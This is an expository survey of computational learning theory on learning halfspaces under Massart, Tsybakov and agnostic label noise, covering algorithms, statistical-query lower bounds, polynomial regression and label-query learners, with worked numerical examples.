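In 1988, at the first Conference on Computational Learning Theory, Robert Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn ORs of yes/no features under a noise model equivalent to Massart noise. Edith Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in 1997, and Avrim Blum highlighted the question again in a 2003 tutorial. The 1996 algorithm for uniform noise doesn't settle these questions, because it may do no better than guessing under Massart noise.

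The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues starts from a loss function. Suppose that w has length 1, so that |w·x| is the distance of x from the hyperplane. The halfspace sign(w·x) pays (1 − λ)|w·x| for each label it gets wrong and earns back λ|w·x| for each label it gets right, with λ set slightly above η. Averaged over the noise, the loss at x is

(err(x) − λ) × |w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that the halfspace's prediction at x disagrees with the noisy label.

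With a uniform flip rate and λ = η, a learner can simply minimize this loss, because it is zero where the halfspace agrees with the target and positive where it disagrees. Under Massart noise, however, the loss is negative wherever the halfspace agrees with the target and the flip rate is below λ, and it becomes more negative with distance from the hyperplane. A few distant inputs with low flip rates can outweigh many mistakes close to the hyperplane.

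For example, let λ = 0.1 and suppose all labels are correct. A halfspace classifies 10% of the inputs correctly, at distance 1 from its boundary, and the other 90% incorrectly, at distance 0.01. Its loss is −0.1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.0019, which is negative although its error is 90%. Choosing another convex loss does not help, because Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for every convex loss there are Massart data, even with a margin, on which the minimizer does not do noticeably better than guessing.

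Their solution is to trust the halfspace only on inputs farther than some distance T from the boundary. In the example, any T between 0.01 and 1 keeps the 10% that the halfspace gets right. A suitable cutoff exists whenever the total loss is negative. Let A(T) be the average of err(x) − λ over all inputs, counting those closer than T as zero. An input at distance |w·x| contributes for exactly the cutoffs from 0 to |w·x|, so the average of A(T) over all T between 0 and 1 equals the loss. If the loss is negative, A(T) must be negative for some T, and beyond that distance the halfspace has error below λ.

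The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Use gradient descent to find a halfspace with negative loss on the inputs that have no prediction yet.
2. Find a cutoff beyond which its error on a sample is at most about η + ε.
3. Fix its predictions there, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest until only a fraction ε remains.

The algorithm outputs a list of halfspaces with cutoffs. With margin γ, it needs about 1/(γε) rounds and 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Without a margin, it first removes outliers, much as the 1996 algorithm did.

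The proof uses the Massart assumption only to show that every round has a solution with negative loss to find. The target is always one, because its error on any set of remaining inputs is at most η, which is below λ. This is also why the proof can't guarantee error below η. If λ were below η, the remaining inputs might all have flip rate η, and then even the target would have positive loss.

When OPT is below η, a margin gives a tiny improvement. For η = 0.4, OPT = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, the proof guarantees a gain of about 0.0001.

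Chen and colleagues showed how to output a single halfspace with the same guarantee. Their method checks the current halfspace on slabs around its boundary and takes a gradient step on the slab where its loss is worst, so distant inputs can no longer offset mistakes near the boundary. They also showed how to turn any accurate predictor, however complicated, into a halfspace with nearly the same error, using polynomially many examples. The difficulty of learning under Massart noise therefore doesn't come from requiring the output to be a halfspace, whereas in the NP-hardness results on fitting halfspaces it does.

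### Three lower bounds

Chen and colleagues were the first to show that no efficient SQ algorithm can lower the error from η to OPT. They ran their argument about correlational queries in reverse. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits and the learner knows this. An adversary can choose η(x) so that the weights 1 − 2η(x) turn the uniform distribution into any D′ whose probabilities are all within a factor of 1 ± η of uniform. Queries that ignore the label tell the learner nothing new, because it already knows the input distribution. The other queries return noiseless correlations under D′, up to a known constant. An SQ algorithm that coped with the noise would therefore learn halfspaces from correlational queries alone under every such D′, and Feldman had shown that this takes too many queries.

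For n input bits and flip rates of at most 2^(−ck), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, they prove that reaching error

OPT + 2^(−k)/12

takes at least (n/8k)^(k/9) queries of tolerance (n/8k)^(−k/9), for every large enough k. To raise the number of queries by roughly another factor of n, k must increase by 9, which makes the excess error 512 times smaller. The bound is therefore superpolynomial only for learners that must come extremely close to OPT. In these data OPT is η/(2(1 + η)), or about half of η, so the 2019 algorithm was already within a factor of about two of the optimum. An algorithm with error 1.01 × OPT would not have contradicted the theorem.

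Diakonikolas and Kane removed this limitation. Let c and c′ be positive constants with c + c′ < 1. In m dimensions, with m large enough, an SQ algorithm cannot guarantee error below a constant times η using at most

exp(log^(1+c) m) queries of tolerance exp(−log^(1+c) m).

This holds even when OPT = exp(−log^c′ m). The number of queries is m^(log^c m), which is superpolynomial. Because OPT goes to zero as the dimension grows while η stays fixed, no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error of 10 × OPT, 1,000 × OPT or even √OPT. When η is close to 1/2, the limit sharpens to 1/2 minus a constant multiple of √(1/2 − η).

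A constant factor still separated this bound from the algorithm's η + ε. Nasser and Tiegel closed the gap in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. For M-dimensional halfspaces and any ζ ≤ η ≤ 1/2, let

l = log M / [(log log M)³ × log(1/ζ)] and τ = M^(−Θ(l)),

where Θ(l) means a constant multiple of l. If l is large enough, no SQ algorithm that makes at most 1/τ queries of tolerance τ can guarantee error below η − τ. This is true even if OPT is at most ζ and every flip rate is either 0 or η. For any fixed ζ, l grows with M, so the required number of queries eventually exceeds every polynomial in M.

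The theorem holds even when OPT shrinks as fast as exp(−log^c M) for a constant c below 1, but OPT can't shrink much faster, because the problem becomes easy when OPT is on the order of (log M)/M. At that noise level, a batch whose size is proportional to M contains no wrong label with at least inverse-polynomial probability. A learner can draw polynomially many batches, run linear programming on each, and keep the hypothesis that does best on fresh data.

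Since the 2019 algorithm can run on statistical queries, η is the best error that efficient SQ algorithms can guarantee. Other efficient algorithms might in principle do better, but Diakonikolas and Zarifis point to cryptographic evidence that the same limit applies to them.

### How to hide a halfspace

Both of the stronger proofs start from the hidden-direction classification problem, in which positive and negative examples follow distributions A and B, respectively, along a secret direction. The labels are hard for SQ algorithms to predict when A and B match Gaussian moments, but for the result to apply to halfspaces with Massart noise, some halfspace must also predict the labels well.

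No halfspace in the original coordinates can do this. For any halfspace f, there are two polynomials of fairly low degree, one always above f and one always below it, whose Gaussian averages are almost equal. Because the moments match, each polynomial has the same average under A and under B as under the Gaussian. The average of f lies between the two polynomial averages in each case, so f predicts +1 about equally often on positive and negative examples.

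Diakonikolas and Kane get around this with a polynomial threshold function, which outputs the sign of a polynomial. Along the secret direction, such a function can switch between +1 and −1 many times, so it can follow alternating bands. It also becomes an ordinary halfspace if every product of coordinates, up to the polynomial's degree, is added as a new coordinate. For example, the inside of the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 is not a halfspace in the plane, but if each point is written as (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²), the inside is the set where the third and fifth coordinates add up to less than 1, which is a halfspace in five dimensions. The new coordinates contain no new information, so the problem is just as hard for SQ algorithms as before.

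The new dimension M must stay small compared with the lower bound. Evenly spaced bands make this possible because they closely match Gaussian moments. With spacing δ, the mismatch shrinks roughly like exp(−1/δ²). A spacing of about 1/√m therefore makes it exponentially small in the original dimension m, and the polynomial needs a degree of only about √m. Ignoring constants, m = 10,000 gives degree 100 and at most about 10^400 products, while the lower bound on queries is around 2^10,000, or 10^3,010. That is more than M^7, and the exponent grows with m.

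A polynomial can change sign only finitely often, so the alternating bands must stop somewhere. Nasser and Tiegel use label noise beyond that point. In their construction, a label is positive with overall probability 1 − η, and both A and B consist of narrow, evenly spaced slices of a Gaussian. Near the center, Nasser and Tiegel shift the slices of B slightly so that they lie between those of A, which makes every label there predictable. Far from the center, A and B are identical, so each input is still positive with probability 1 − η. If the target predicts +1 there, the flip rate is exactly η, which the Massart model allows.

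The shift near the center has to be very small, because moving the middle slices without the outer ones changes the moments. The slices must then be even narrower, which makes the chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian very large. Nasser and Tiegel therefore had to adapt the general bound for hidden directions so that it holds for larger divergences.

Diakonikolas and Kane had used bands that widen with distance until they overlap. Far from the center, they could only show that A is at least some constant fraction of B, so they lost a constant factor. Suppose η = 0.4 and A is half as dense as B there. With 60% positive labels, the flip rate would be 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 57%. Bringing it down to 40% requires raising the share of positive labels to 75%, and always predicting +1 then has error 0.25 instead of 0.4.

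### What the bound means for a cap of 40%

Now suppose that η = 0.4 and only one input in 1,000 lies in the noisy outer region. About 4 labels in 10,000 are wrong, so the best halfspace has error 0.0004. Always predicting +1 has error 0.4. As the dimension grows, every efficient SQ algorithm, including the 2019 one, does essentially no better than that on some data of this kind.

A learner that doesn't know the secret direction cannot tell from such data that nearly all the labels are reliable, because they look as if they were drawn at random with 60% positives. At η = 1/2, the same construction gives labels that look like fair coin flips, although nearly all of them are correct.

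The theorem describes growth with dimension and does not directly apply to problems of ordinary size. It requires l to exceed an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, the one-in-a-thousand example would need a dimension of about 10^1,700. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm with much lower error for halfspaces with a thousand features, though nobody has found one that guarantees such an error.

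### Tsybakov noise

In the Tsybakov model there is no cap below 1/2, but flip rates close to 1/2 must be rare: for constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1,

P[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A × t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2.

The hard Massart data can also satisfy this condition. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most a fraction t of the inputs may have a flip rate within t of 1/2. This holds if 1% of inputs have flip rate 0.49 and the rest have flip rate 0. The optimal error is then 0.0049, but the lower bound on error for Massart noise is 0.49.

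As the dimension grows, the share of unreliable examples can shrink towards zero while their flip rate approaches 1/2. Nasser and Tiegel conclude that, for constant A and α bounded away from 1, efficient SQ algorithms cannot guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2 under Tsybakov noise. In principle, about AM/ε^(2−α) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to reach an error of OPT + ε.

### What well-behaved inputs buy

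These lower bounds use very unusual inputs, where most coordinates are products of a few others. If the inputs are Gaussian, efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces through the origin with error close to OPT instead of η. The first such algorithm, from 2015, assumed inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a flip rate below about one in a million. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* that later algorithms reach OPT + ε for every η below 1/2, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). These algorithms also work for other log-concave distributions (bell-shaped and similar ones) once they are centered and scaled to have equal variance in every direction.

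Halfspaces that do not pass through the origin are harder. A standard trick is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, which turns the threshold into one more weight. But the extended inputs are no longer Gaussian, so the efficient algorithms lose their guarantee. Let p be the share of inputs in the rarer class. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches OPT + ε with

d^O(log(min(1/p, 1/ε))) × (a polynomial in 1/ε)

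examples, for η bounded away from 1/2. They also prove a matching lower bound: when p is above ε, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log(1/p))) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries. With a uniform flip rate, by contrast, about d/ε² examples are enough for any halfspace.

The difficulty again comes from moments. Suppose some polynomial q has a Gaussian average of zero and the same sign as the target everywhere. Then q(x) is positively correlated with the labels whatever the noise, since

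E[q(x)ỹ] = E[|q(x)| × (1 − 2η(x))] > 0.

A learner can detect this correlation by measuring averages of products of coordinates with the label. For a halfspace through the origin, q(x) = w·x works and has degree 1. For a halfspace with threshold θ along a direction of length 1, a polynomial with the right sign must be positive only on the rare side, and its average can be zero only if it is very large there. That takes a higher degree. Working out the lowest possible degree gives:

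| Threshold up to | Rarer class at least | Lowest degree of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 1.73 | 4.2% | 5 |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 2.86 | 0.2% | 9 |

In 100 dimensions, there are already about 26 billion products of up to seven coordinates. The required degree grows in proportion to log(1/p), which gives the exponent in the sample size. When no such low-degree polynomial exists, a duality argument from linear programming shows that an adversary can choose flip rates so that no low-degree average reveals the labels.

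The algorithm also uses polynomials, to detect errors in a guessed halfspace. For the true halfspace, the average of (w·x − θ)ỹ stays nonnegative under any nonnegative weighting of the inputs. If the guess has too high an error, some weighting makes its average negative, and the learner can use that weighting to correct the guess. The best weighting would concentrate on the region where the guess is wrong. An exponential function of x does this well because it effectively moves the center of the Gaussian into the rare region, but it is hard to optimize. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace it with the square of a polynomial of degree about log(1/p), which they can find efficiently after estimating the moments.

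If η = 1/2 is allowed, even halfspaces through the origin are hard to learn, with an SQ complexity of d^Ω(log(1/ε)). An adversary can then make the labels completely random except in a thin strip away from the origin, where the learner again faces a halfspace with a nonzero threshold.

All these guarantees depend on the inputs being Gaussian and the noise being Massart. A testable learner either certifies that its hypothesis is within ε of OPT or rejects the data, and it must usually accept when the assumptions hold. For halfspaces through the origin, *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives a polynomial-time testable learner when η is a fixed distance below 1/2. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends testable learning to all halfspaces, with a running time whose exponent is polynomial in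 log(1/ε) for fixed η.

The check becomes much harder as η approaches 1/2. With β = 1 − 2η, a testable SQ learner must have complexity of about d^(1/β²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, even for halfspaces that nearly pass through the origin. At η = 0.4, 1/β² is 25. Without the check, the complexity for halfspaces through the origin is only polynomial in 1/β.

### When the target drifts

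The best classifier can also change over time, as when spammers change their wording. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study a learner that receives one example per round and must predict the next label. Between rounds, the probability of any event can change by at most Δ. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but the halfspace in each round must have margin γ. Their efficient algorithm reaches error

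η + Õ(Δ^(1/3)/γ),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. With unlimited computation, a learner could reach OPT plus about Δ^(1/2)/γ.

The exponents come from choosing how many recent examples to use. Older examples are out of date, so using the last W examples adds an error of about WΔ. An efficient learner also has a sampling error of about 1/√W, so its best window is W = Δ^(−2/3) and its total error is about Δ^(1/3). Exhaustive search has a sampling error of about 1/W, so its best window is W = Δ^(−1/2) and its total error is about Δ^(1/2). For Δ = one in a million, ignoring the margin and constants, the efficient learner uses the last 10,000 examples and has an excess error of about 0.01, while exhaustive search uses the last 1,000 and has an excess error of about 0.001.

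Ma and colleagues also give evidence that efficient learners cannot avoid the exponent 1/3. Their lower bound applies to low-degree polynomial tests, which decide between two hypotheses by evaluating a polynomial in the data, rather than to SQ algorithms. It already holds when every label flips at rate 1/3, so the exponent does not come from varying flip rates. In that uniform case, a version of their algorithm gets within Õ(Δ^(1/3)/γ) of OPT. When the rates vary, the gap from OPT also includes the difference between OPT and η, which remains even if the target stops drifting.

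## What does it cost when labels can be wrong in any pattern?

In agnostic learning, an adversary may reverse every label in a region, which Massart noise with a cap below 1/2 does not allow. With arbitrary inputs, efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot guarantee noticeably better accuracy than guessing, even when some halfspace is almost perfect. With Gaussian inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve error within a constant factor of OPT, but reaching error OPT + ε takes time d^poly(1/ε), where d is the number of coordinates and poly(1/ε) is a fixed power of 1/ε.

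### Arbitrary inputs

For years, the SQ lower bounds for this problem ruled out only error OPT + ε. An efficient algorithm with error 1.001 × OPT would not have contradicted them. Amit Daniely excluded that too, in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*. Let c and ν be any positive constants. On inputs of d bits, no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, even when OPT is at most

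2^(−log^(1−ν) d).

This bound on OPT goes to zero faster than any power of 1/log d, so for large d even a guarantee of 1,000 × OPT or √OPT is out of reach. A margin does not help. The theorem still holds if all but that tiny fraction of examples satisfy y(w·x) > 1, for weights whose absolute values add up to at most a polynomial in d. (Daniely also proves the limit for all efficient algorithms, under an unproved assumption about random logical formulas.)

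Nasser and Tiegel's later lower bound applies even when the adversary cannot make any label more likely to be wrong than right. This is Massart noise with a cap of exactly 1/2, a special case of agnostic learning.

In d dimensions, the known efficient algorithms beat guessing only when OPT is at most about (log d)/d, where linear programming on small batches still works. For d = 1,000, that is below about 1%, ignoring constants.

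### Polynomial regression

Much more is possible if the labels are arbitrary but the inputs are not. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2005), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, gave an algorithm that reaches OPT + ε in polynomial time for any fixed ε. It works when the inputs are uniformly random bits, evenly spread over a sphere, or log-concave. It fits a polynomial of some degree k to the labels:

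1. Draw a sample and compute all products of up to k coordinates for every input.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the smallest average of |p(x) − y| on the sample.
3. Choose the cutoff t between −1 and 1 for which sign(p(x) − t) makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.
4. Repeat about (4/ε) × ln(2/δ) times with fresh samples, and keep the hypothesis with the lowest error on its own sample.

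The second step is a linear program. It gives each example an extra variable z that must be at least p(x) − y and at least y − p(x), and it minimizes the sum of these variables. The repetitions protect against a sample in which a few extreme values of a good polynomial inflate its average error.

To see why this works, let c be the best halfspace. The distance |y − c(x)| is 2 when c is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average is 2 × OPT. If some polynomial is within ε of c on average, it is within 2 × OPT + ε of the labels on average. The fitted polynomial is at least as close to the labels on average, apart from sampling error.

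The cutoff turns this distance into a classification error. Suppose p(x) = 0.4 and the label y is +1. A cutoff drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 gives the wrong prediction when it exceeds 0.4. This happens with probability 0.3, which is half of |p(x) − y|. The probability of a wrong prediction is always at most half the distance, so a random cutoff has an average error of at most OPT + ε/2. The best cutoff does at least as well.

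Least squares is more familiar than minimizing absolute error, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Reversing a label changes the squared error (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large, but changes the absolute error |p(x) − y| by at most 2. Kalai and colleagues show that a least-squares version on random bits reaches error 8 × OPT + ε.

The running time is about d^k, where k is the degree. A low degree is enough for functions whose value rarely changes when the input changes slightly. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) states the general rule that if flipping each input bit with probability s changes the function's value with probability at most α(s), then a degree of about 1/s is enough once α(s) is about ε². For halfspaces, α(s) is roughly √s, so s is about ε⁴ and the running time is d^O(1/ε⁴).

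That analysis first bounds the average squared distance between the halfspace and the polynomial, which gives a higher degree than necessary. For a halfspace through the origin and Gaussian inputs, one can directly compute the smallest possible average distance, which is about 0.89/√k for large k. The excess error is at most half of that, or about 0.44/√k. An excess of 0.1 then takes degree 20 instead of about 160, and an excess of 0.05 takes degree 80. In 100 dimensions, a polynomial of degree 20 has about 3 × 10^22 coefficients. For halfspaces in general, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites a learner from 2023 that takes time d^Õ(1/ε²) and also tests whether the inputs are Gaussian.

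Polynomial regression also helps with arbitrary inputs if low-degree polynomials approximate the class at every point. For an OR of d yes/no features, a degree of about √d × log(1/ε) is enough. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues can therefore learn ORs agnostically in time 2^Õ(√d × log(1/ε)), which is far below 2^d but not polynomial.

### Bands of wrong labels

The exponent of about 1/ε² is close to the best that SQ algorithms can achieve on Gaussian inputs, because an adversary can arrange the wrong labels so that no low-degree polynomial correlates with the labels at all.

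If labels come from a halfspace through the origin with secret direction v, and every label farther than 1.18 from the boundary is reversed, about 24% of the labels are wrong. The average of yx, which would otherwise point along v, is then exactly zero, because the contributions of the distant, mislabeled inputs cancel those of the more numerous inputs near the boundary. By symmetry, products of two coordinates are also uncorrelated with the label. A learner that uses only the label's correlations with polynomials of degree up to 2 therefore cannot distinguish the labels from random coin flips, even though sign(v·x) predicts 76% of them correctly.

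By alternating correct and reversed labels over more bands, the adversary can hide the direction up to higher degrees. If it instead reverses the labels at distances between 0.93 and 1.96, about 30% are wrong, the correlations vanish up to degree 4, and the halfspace's advantage over guessing falls from 26 percentage points to 20. By linear programming duality, the largest advantage possible when all correlations up to degree k vanish is half the average distance from the halfspace to the nearest polynomial of degree k. For large k this is about 0.44/√k, the same quantity that limits the excess error of polynomial regression. The adversary can therefore hide an advantage of 5 points up to a degree of about 80.

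The rest is the hidden-direction argument. Lower bounds from 2020 had shown that the exponent of d must grow as some power of 1/ε, and Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis made this more precise in 2021. As *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) restates their result, telling such labels from coin flips takes either a query of tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries. As in the earlier constructions, learning is at least as hard as telling them apart. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives the cost for halfspaces as

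Q/τ² ≥ d^Ω(1/ε²),

where Q is the number of queries and τ the smallest tolerance. It extends the bound to classifiers that label points by whether they lie inside a ball, because a large enough ball can imitate any halfspace.

The match between regression and the SQ bounds implies that, with Gaussian inputs or uniform bits, any class that SQ algorithms can learn agnostically must have good low-degree approximations. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) uses this to show that, within the SQ model, any reasonable class that is efficiently learnable with arbitrary labels is also efficiently learnable when an adversary can corrupt both the inputs and the labels of a bounded share of examples.

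### Settling for a multiple of OPT

In the banded data, OPT is large. When the halfspace has an advantage of 5 points, OPT is 0.45, and guessing has error 0.5, which is only 1.11 times OPT. The data are therefore no obstacle to an algorithm that guarantees error of at most 2 × OPT. Diakonikolas and Kane call the hardness results for Gaussian inputs very fragile because efficient algorithms reach error within a constant multiple of OPT.

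Even regression of degree 1 comes fairly close. On a sphere it amounts to averaging yx and using the result as the weight vector. An adversary can tilt this average by reversing labels of inputs that lie far out to the side. With OPT = 0.02 in high dimension, such an attack tilts it by about 7 degrees, so the learner's halfspace disagrees with the best one on about 4% of inputs. A fraction OPT of the inputs lies about √log(1/OPT) out or farther, which accounts for the error that Kalai and colleagues prove:

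O(OPT × √log(1/OPT)) + ε.

Awasthi, Balcan and Long removed the logarithm with a technique called localization, which guarantees error O(OPT) + ε. Suppose OPT = 0.01 and the current guess is off by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The learner uses only the inputs in a band within 0.2 of the guessed boundary, about 16% of all inputs. Even if all the wrong labels are in the band, they make up at most one in 16 of its labels, few enough for the learner to reduce the angular error by a constant factor and then narrow the band. Progress can stop once the band contains only about 2% of inputs, since half of its labels could then be wrong. By that point the guess disagrees with the best halfspace on a fraction of inputs comparable to OPT.

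Halfspaces with a threshold far from the origin are harder to handle because one class is rare, and the wrong labels may outnumber it. Zheng (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, finds a region that the boundary divides more evenly, where the problem reduces to learning a halfspace through the origin. The algorithm outputs a halfspace with error at most C × OPT + ε for a constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, without knowing the mean or covariance of the inputs.

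For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the constant can be as close to 1 as desired. *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) gives an algorithm that reaches error (1 + μ) × OPT in polynomial time for every fixed μ > 0, though the exponent grows as μ shrinks. An excess error of 0.01 corresponds to μ = 0.5 if OPT is 0.02, but to μ of about 0.02 if OPT is 0.45. Reaching a small excess error therefore takes a lot of computation mainly when even the best halfspace has a high error rate.

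Another way to reduce the running time is to use a weaker benchmark. *A Near-optimal SQ Lower Bound for Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Boolean Halfspaces* (2026) compares the learner with the best halfspace after each input bit has been flipped with probability σ. The flips make a halfspace less accurate if its correct predictions depend on the exact values of a few bits. With uniform inputs, polynomial regression comes within ε of this benchmark in time d^O(log(1/ε)/σ). For fixed σ, the exponent grows only like log(1/ε), and a nearly matching SQ lower bound shows that SQ algorithms can't do much better.

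### Choosing which points to have labeled

So far the learner has not been able to choose its inputs. In some settings it can construct an input and request its label, for example by running an experiment or consulting an expert. Feldman asked in 2008 whether such label queries make agnostic learning of halfspaces faster. In *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved that queries do make it faster when the inputs are Gaussian. Their algorithm reaches OPT + ε in time poly(d) × 2^poly(1/ε), so the exponent of d no longer depends on ε.

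In the banded data, a learner with label queries could take one positive and one negative point and repeatedly halve the segment between them until it finds a place where the label changes. Only movement along the secret direction v changes the label there, so the learner could find v by testing points around that single crossing.

Real labels may be much messier, so the algorithm works with a smoothed version of them. At each of many random points x, it requests labels at

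√(1 − ρ²) x + ρz,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ sets the amount of smoothing. The average of z times the label is proportional to the gradient of the smoothed label function, which shows the directions in which the labels change near x. The algorithm collects these gradients and keeps only the directions in which they are large. The mean squared length of the gradients is at most 1/ρ², however large d is, so at most 1/(ρ²λ) perpendicular directions can each have a mean square above λ. For suitable ρ and λ, a number of directions polynomial in 1/ε is enough. Polynomial regression then runs in this small space, where its cost no longer depends on d.

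Random examples give no such local information. In 100 dimensions, two Gaussian inputs are typically about 14 apart, and a sample of any realistic size contains no close neighbors from which to estimate a gradient.

This does not contradict the SQ bounds, which apply to averages over the whole input distribution. In high dimension, a small neighborhood of any point has so little probability under a Gaussian that its labels barely affect the average. The oracle can answer as if every label were a coin flip, while a learner that can request labels at neighboring points sees the pattern. For Gaussian inputs, then, much of the difficulty arises because random examples reveal little to an efficient learner, and letting the learner choose which points are labeled removes that difficulty.

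Diakonikolas and colleagues note that learning from arbitrary inputs remains hard even with label queries. When the inputs occupy only a small part of the space, an adversary can give uninformative labels to all other points without adding to the error.

The factor that depends on ε remains very large. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* cites a later query learner that outputs a halfspace in time

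poly(d/ε) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶).

With the hidden constant set to 1, the second term is 10^1,000,000 at ε = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that exponential dependence on a power of 1/ε is unavoidable for query learners that must output a halfspace. Queries therefore have the clearest advantage when d grows and ε shrinks very slowly. If ε is 1/log^c d for a small enough constant c, their algorithm takes polynomial time, while learning from random examples takes superpolynomial time. The known version that checks whether the inputs really are Gaussian, from *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, loses this advantage because it needs d^Õ(1/ε²) samples and queries.

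Label queries can also save labels when a constant multiple of OPT is good enough. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) reaches O(OPT) + ε on Gaussian inputs with about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × polylog(1/ε)

queries, where p is the share of the rarer class and polylog means a power of the logarithm. The first term is the cost of finding one example of that class. With clean labels, a learner could find one quickly by testing points extremely far from the origin. But an adversary can corrupt all those labels almost for free, since such inputs hardly ever occur. The learner therefore has to search among ordinary inputs, and about 1/p queries are necessary.

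### The three noise models compared

The first three rows of the table are for halfspaces with arbitrary inputs, and the last is for Gaussian inputs. All the results assume that the learner cannot choose which points to have labeled.

| Noise | Optimum | Efficient guarantee | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | OPT = η | OPT + ε | No loss of accuracy; with margin γ, data needed grow as 1/(√γ ε²) |
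| Massart | OPT = E[η(x)], at most η | η + ε | Superpolynomial for error noticeably below η, even when OPT is near 0 |
| Agnostic | OPT = lowest error of any halfspace | Better than guessing only if OPT is at most about (log d)/d | Superpolynomial for error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, even when OPT is near 0 |
| Agnostic, Gaussian inputs | As above | C × OPT + ε in polynomial time; OPT + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) for OPT + ε |

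## Which algorithms does a statistical-query lower bound cover?

A statistical query (SQ) lower bound applies to any algorithm that uses the data only by averaging bounded functions of single examples. Most standard methods work this way, sometimes after a small change, but Gaussian elimination does not because it adds up equations from different examples.

### Gradient steps and convex optimization

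Gradient descent lowers the average loss of a model with weights w by repeatedly moving w against the gradient. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each of its d coordinates is one statistical query. For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), coordinate i is the average of

−y x_i / (1 + exp(y w·x)),

which depends on a single example and lies between −1 and 1 if x_i does. One step therefore takes d queries, and T steps take dT.

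A billion steps on a model with a billion weights would be 10^18 queries. Learning parities on 100 bits at tolerance 0.01 takes more than 10^25, so gradient descent with gradients of that accuracy fails on some parity for every choice of loss, model and starting point. (Steps computed from a few examples at a time need a separate argument.)

Estimating a gradient with a separate query for each coordinate demands more accuracy than necessary. If every example's gradient has length at most 1, the average over 1/ε² examples has an error of length about ε, whatever the dimension. But if each of the d queries has an error of τ, the combined error has length τ√d. To keep that length to ε, each query needs tolerance ε/√d, which matches the accuracy of averaging d/ε² examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million examples instead of 10,000.

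Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015) removed this loss in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*. One of their methods first rotates the coordinate system at random. A vector of length 1 then has coordinates of around 1/√d, so the algorithm can multiply them by about √d before querying. Dividing the answers by the same factor afterwards also shrinks the oracle's errors. This method still loses a logarithmic factor, which a second method avoids by using 2d carefully chosen queries.

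With these estimates, standard convex optimization methods need about the same accuracy from queries as they would from samples. For a convex loss on a ball of radius 1, with gradients of length at most 1, they get within ε of the minimum in about 1/ε² steps. This takes about d/ε² queries, each as accurate as an average over 1/ε² examples. If the loss values are bounded but the gradients can be arbitrarily large, about d² log(1/ε) queries with tolerance proportional to ε/d are enough.

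The SQ version of the Perceptron updates its weights with the average of all the misclassified positive (or negative) examples, much as Bylander's noise-tolerant version did. The current halfspace also misclassifies this average, and the target classifies it correctly with the same margin γ, so the usual proof holds if the estimate of the average is within γ/2.

These translations also yield lower bounds on the number of dimensions a representation needs. Suppose N features of an n-bit input turned every parity into a halfspace. An efficient SQ algorithm for halfspaces would then learn parities with a number of queries polynomial in N, so N must be exponential in n. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala use the same reasoning to show that certain convex relaxations for distinguishing satisfiable logical formulas from random ones need exponentially many dimensions.

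### Clustering, moments and spectral methods

Expectation-maximization fits a mixture of clusters by alternating two steps. First it computes r(x), the probability under the current parameters that a point x belongs to a given cluster. Then it updates the cluster's weight to E[r(x)] and its mean to E[r(x)x]/E[r(x)]. In d dimensions, this takes d + 1 queries per cluster, with extreme values of x cut off to keep the queries bounded. Updating the covariance takes another d(d + 1)/2. With two clusters in 100 dimensions, a round uses about 10,300 queries. The k-means algorithm works the same way, except that r(x) is 1 for the nearest cluster and 0 for the others.

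The lower bounds for parallel pancakes therefore apply to expectation-maximization, including versions that restart from many random positions, since restarts only add queries. The bounds also cover local search and simulated annealing when these methods score each candidate solution by an average over the data, which takes one query per candidate.

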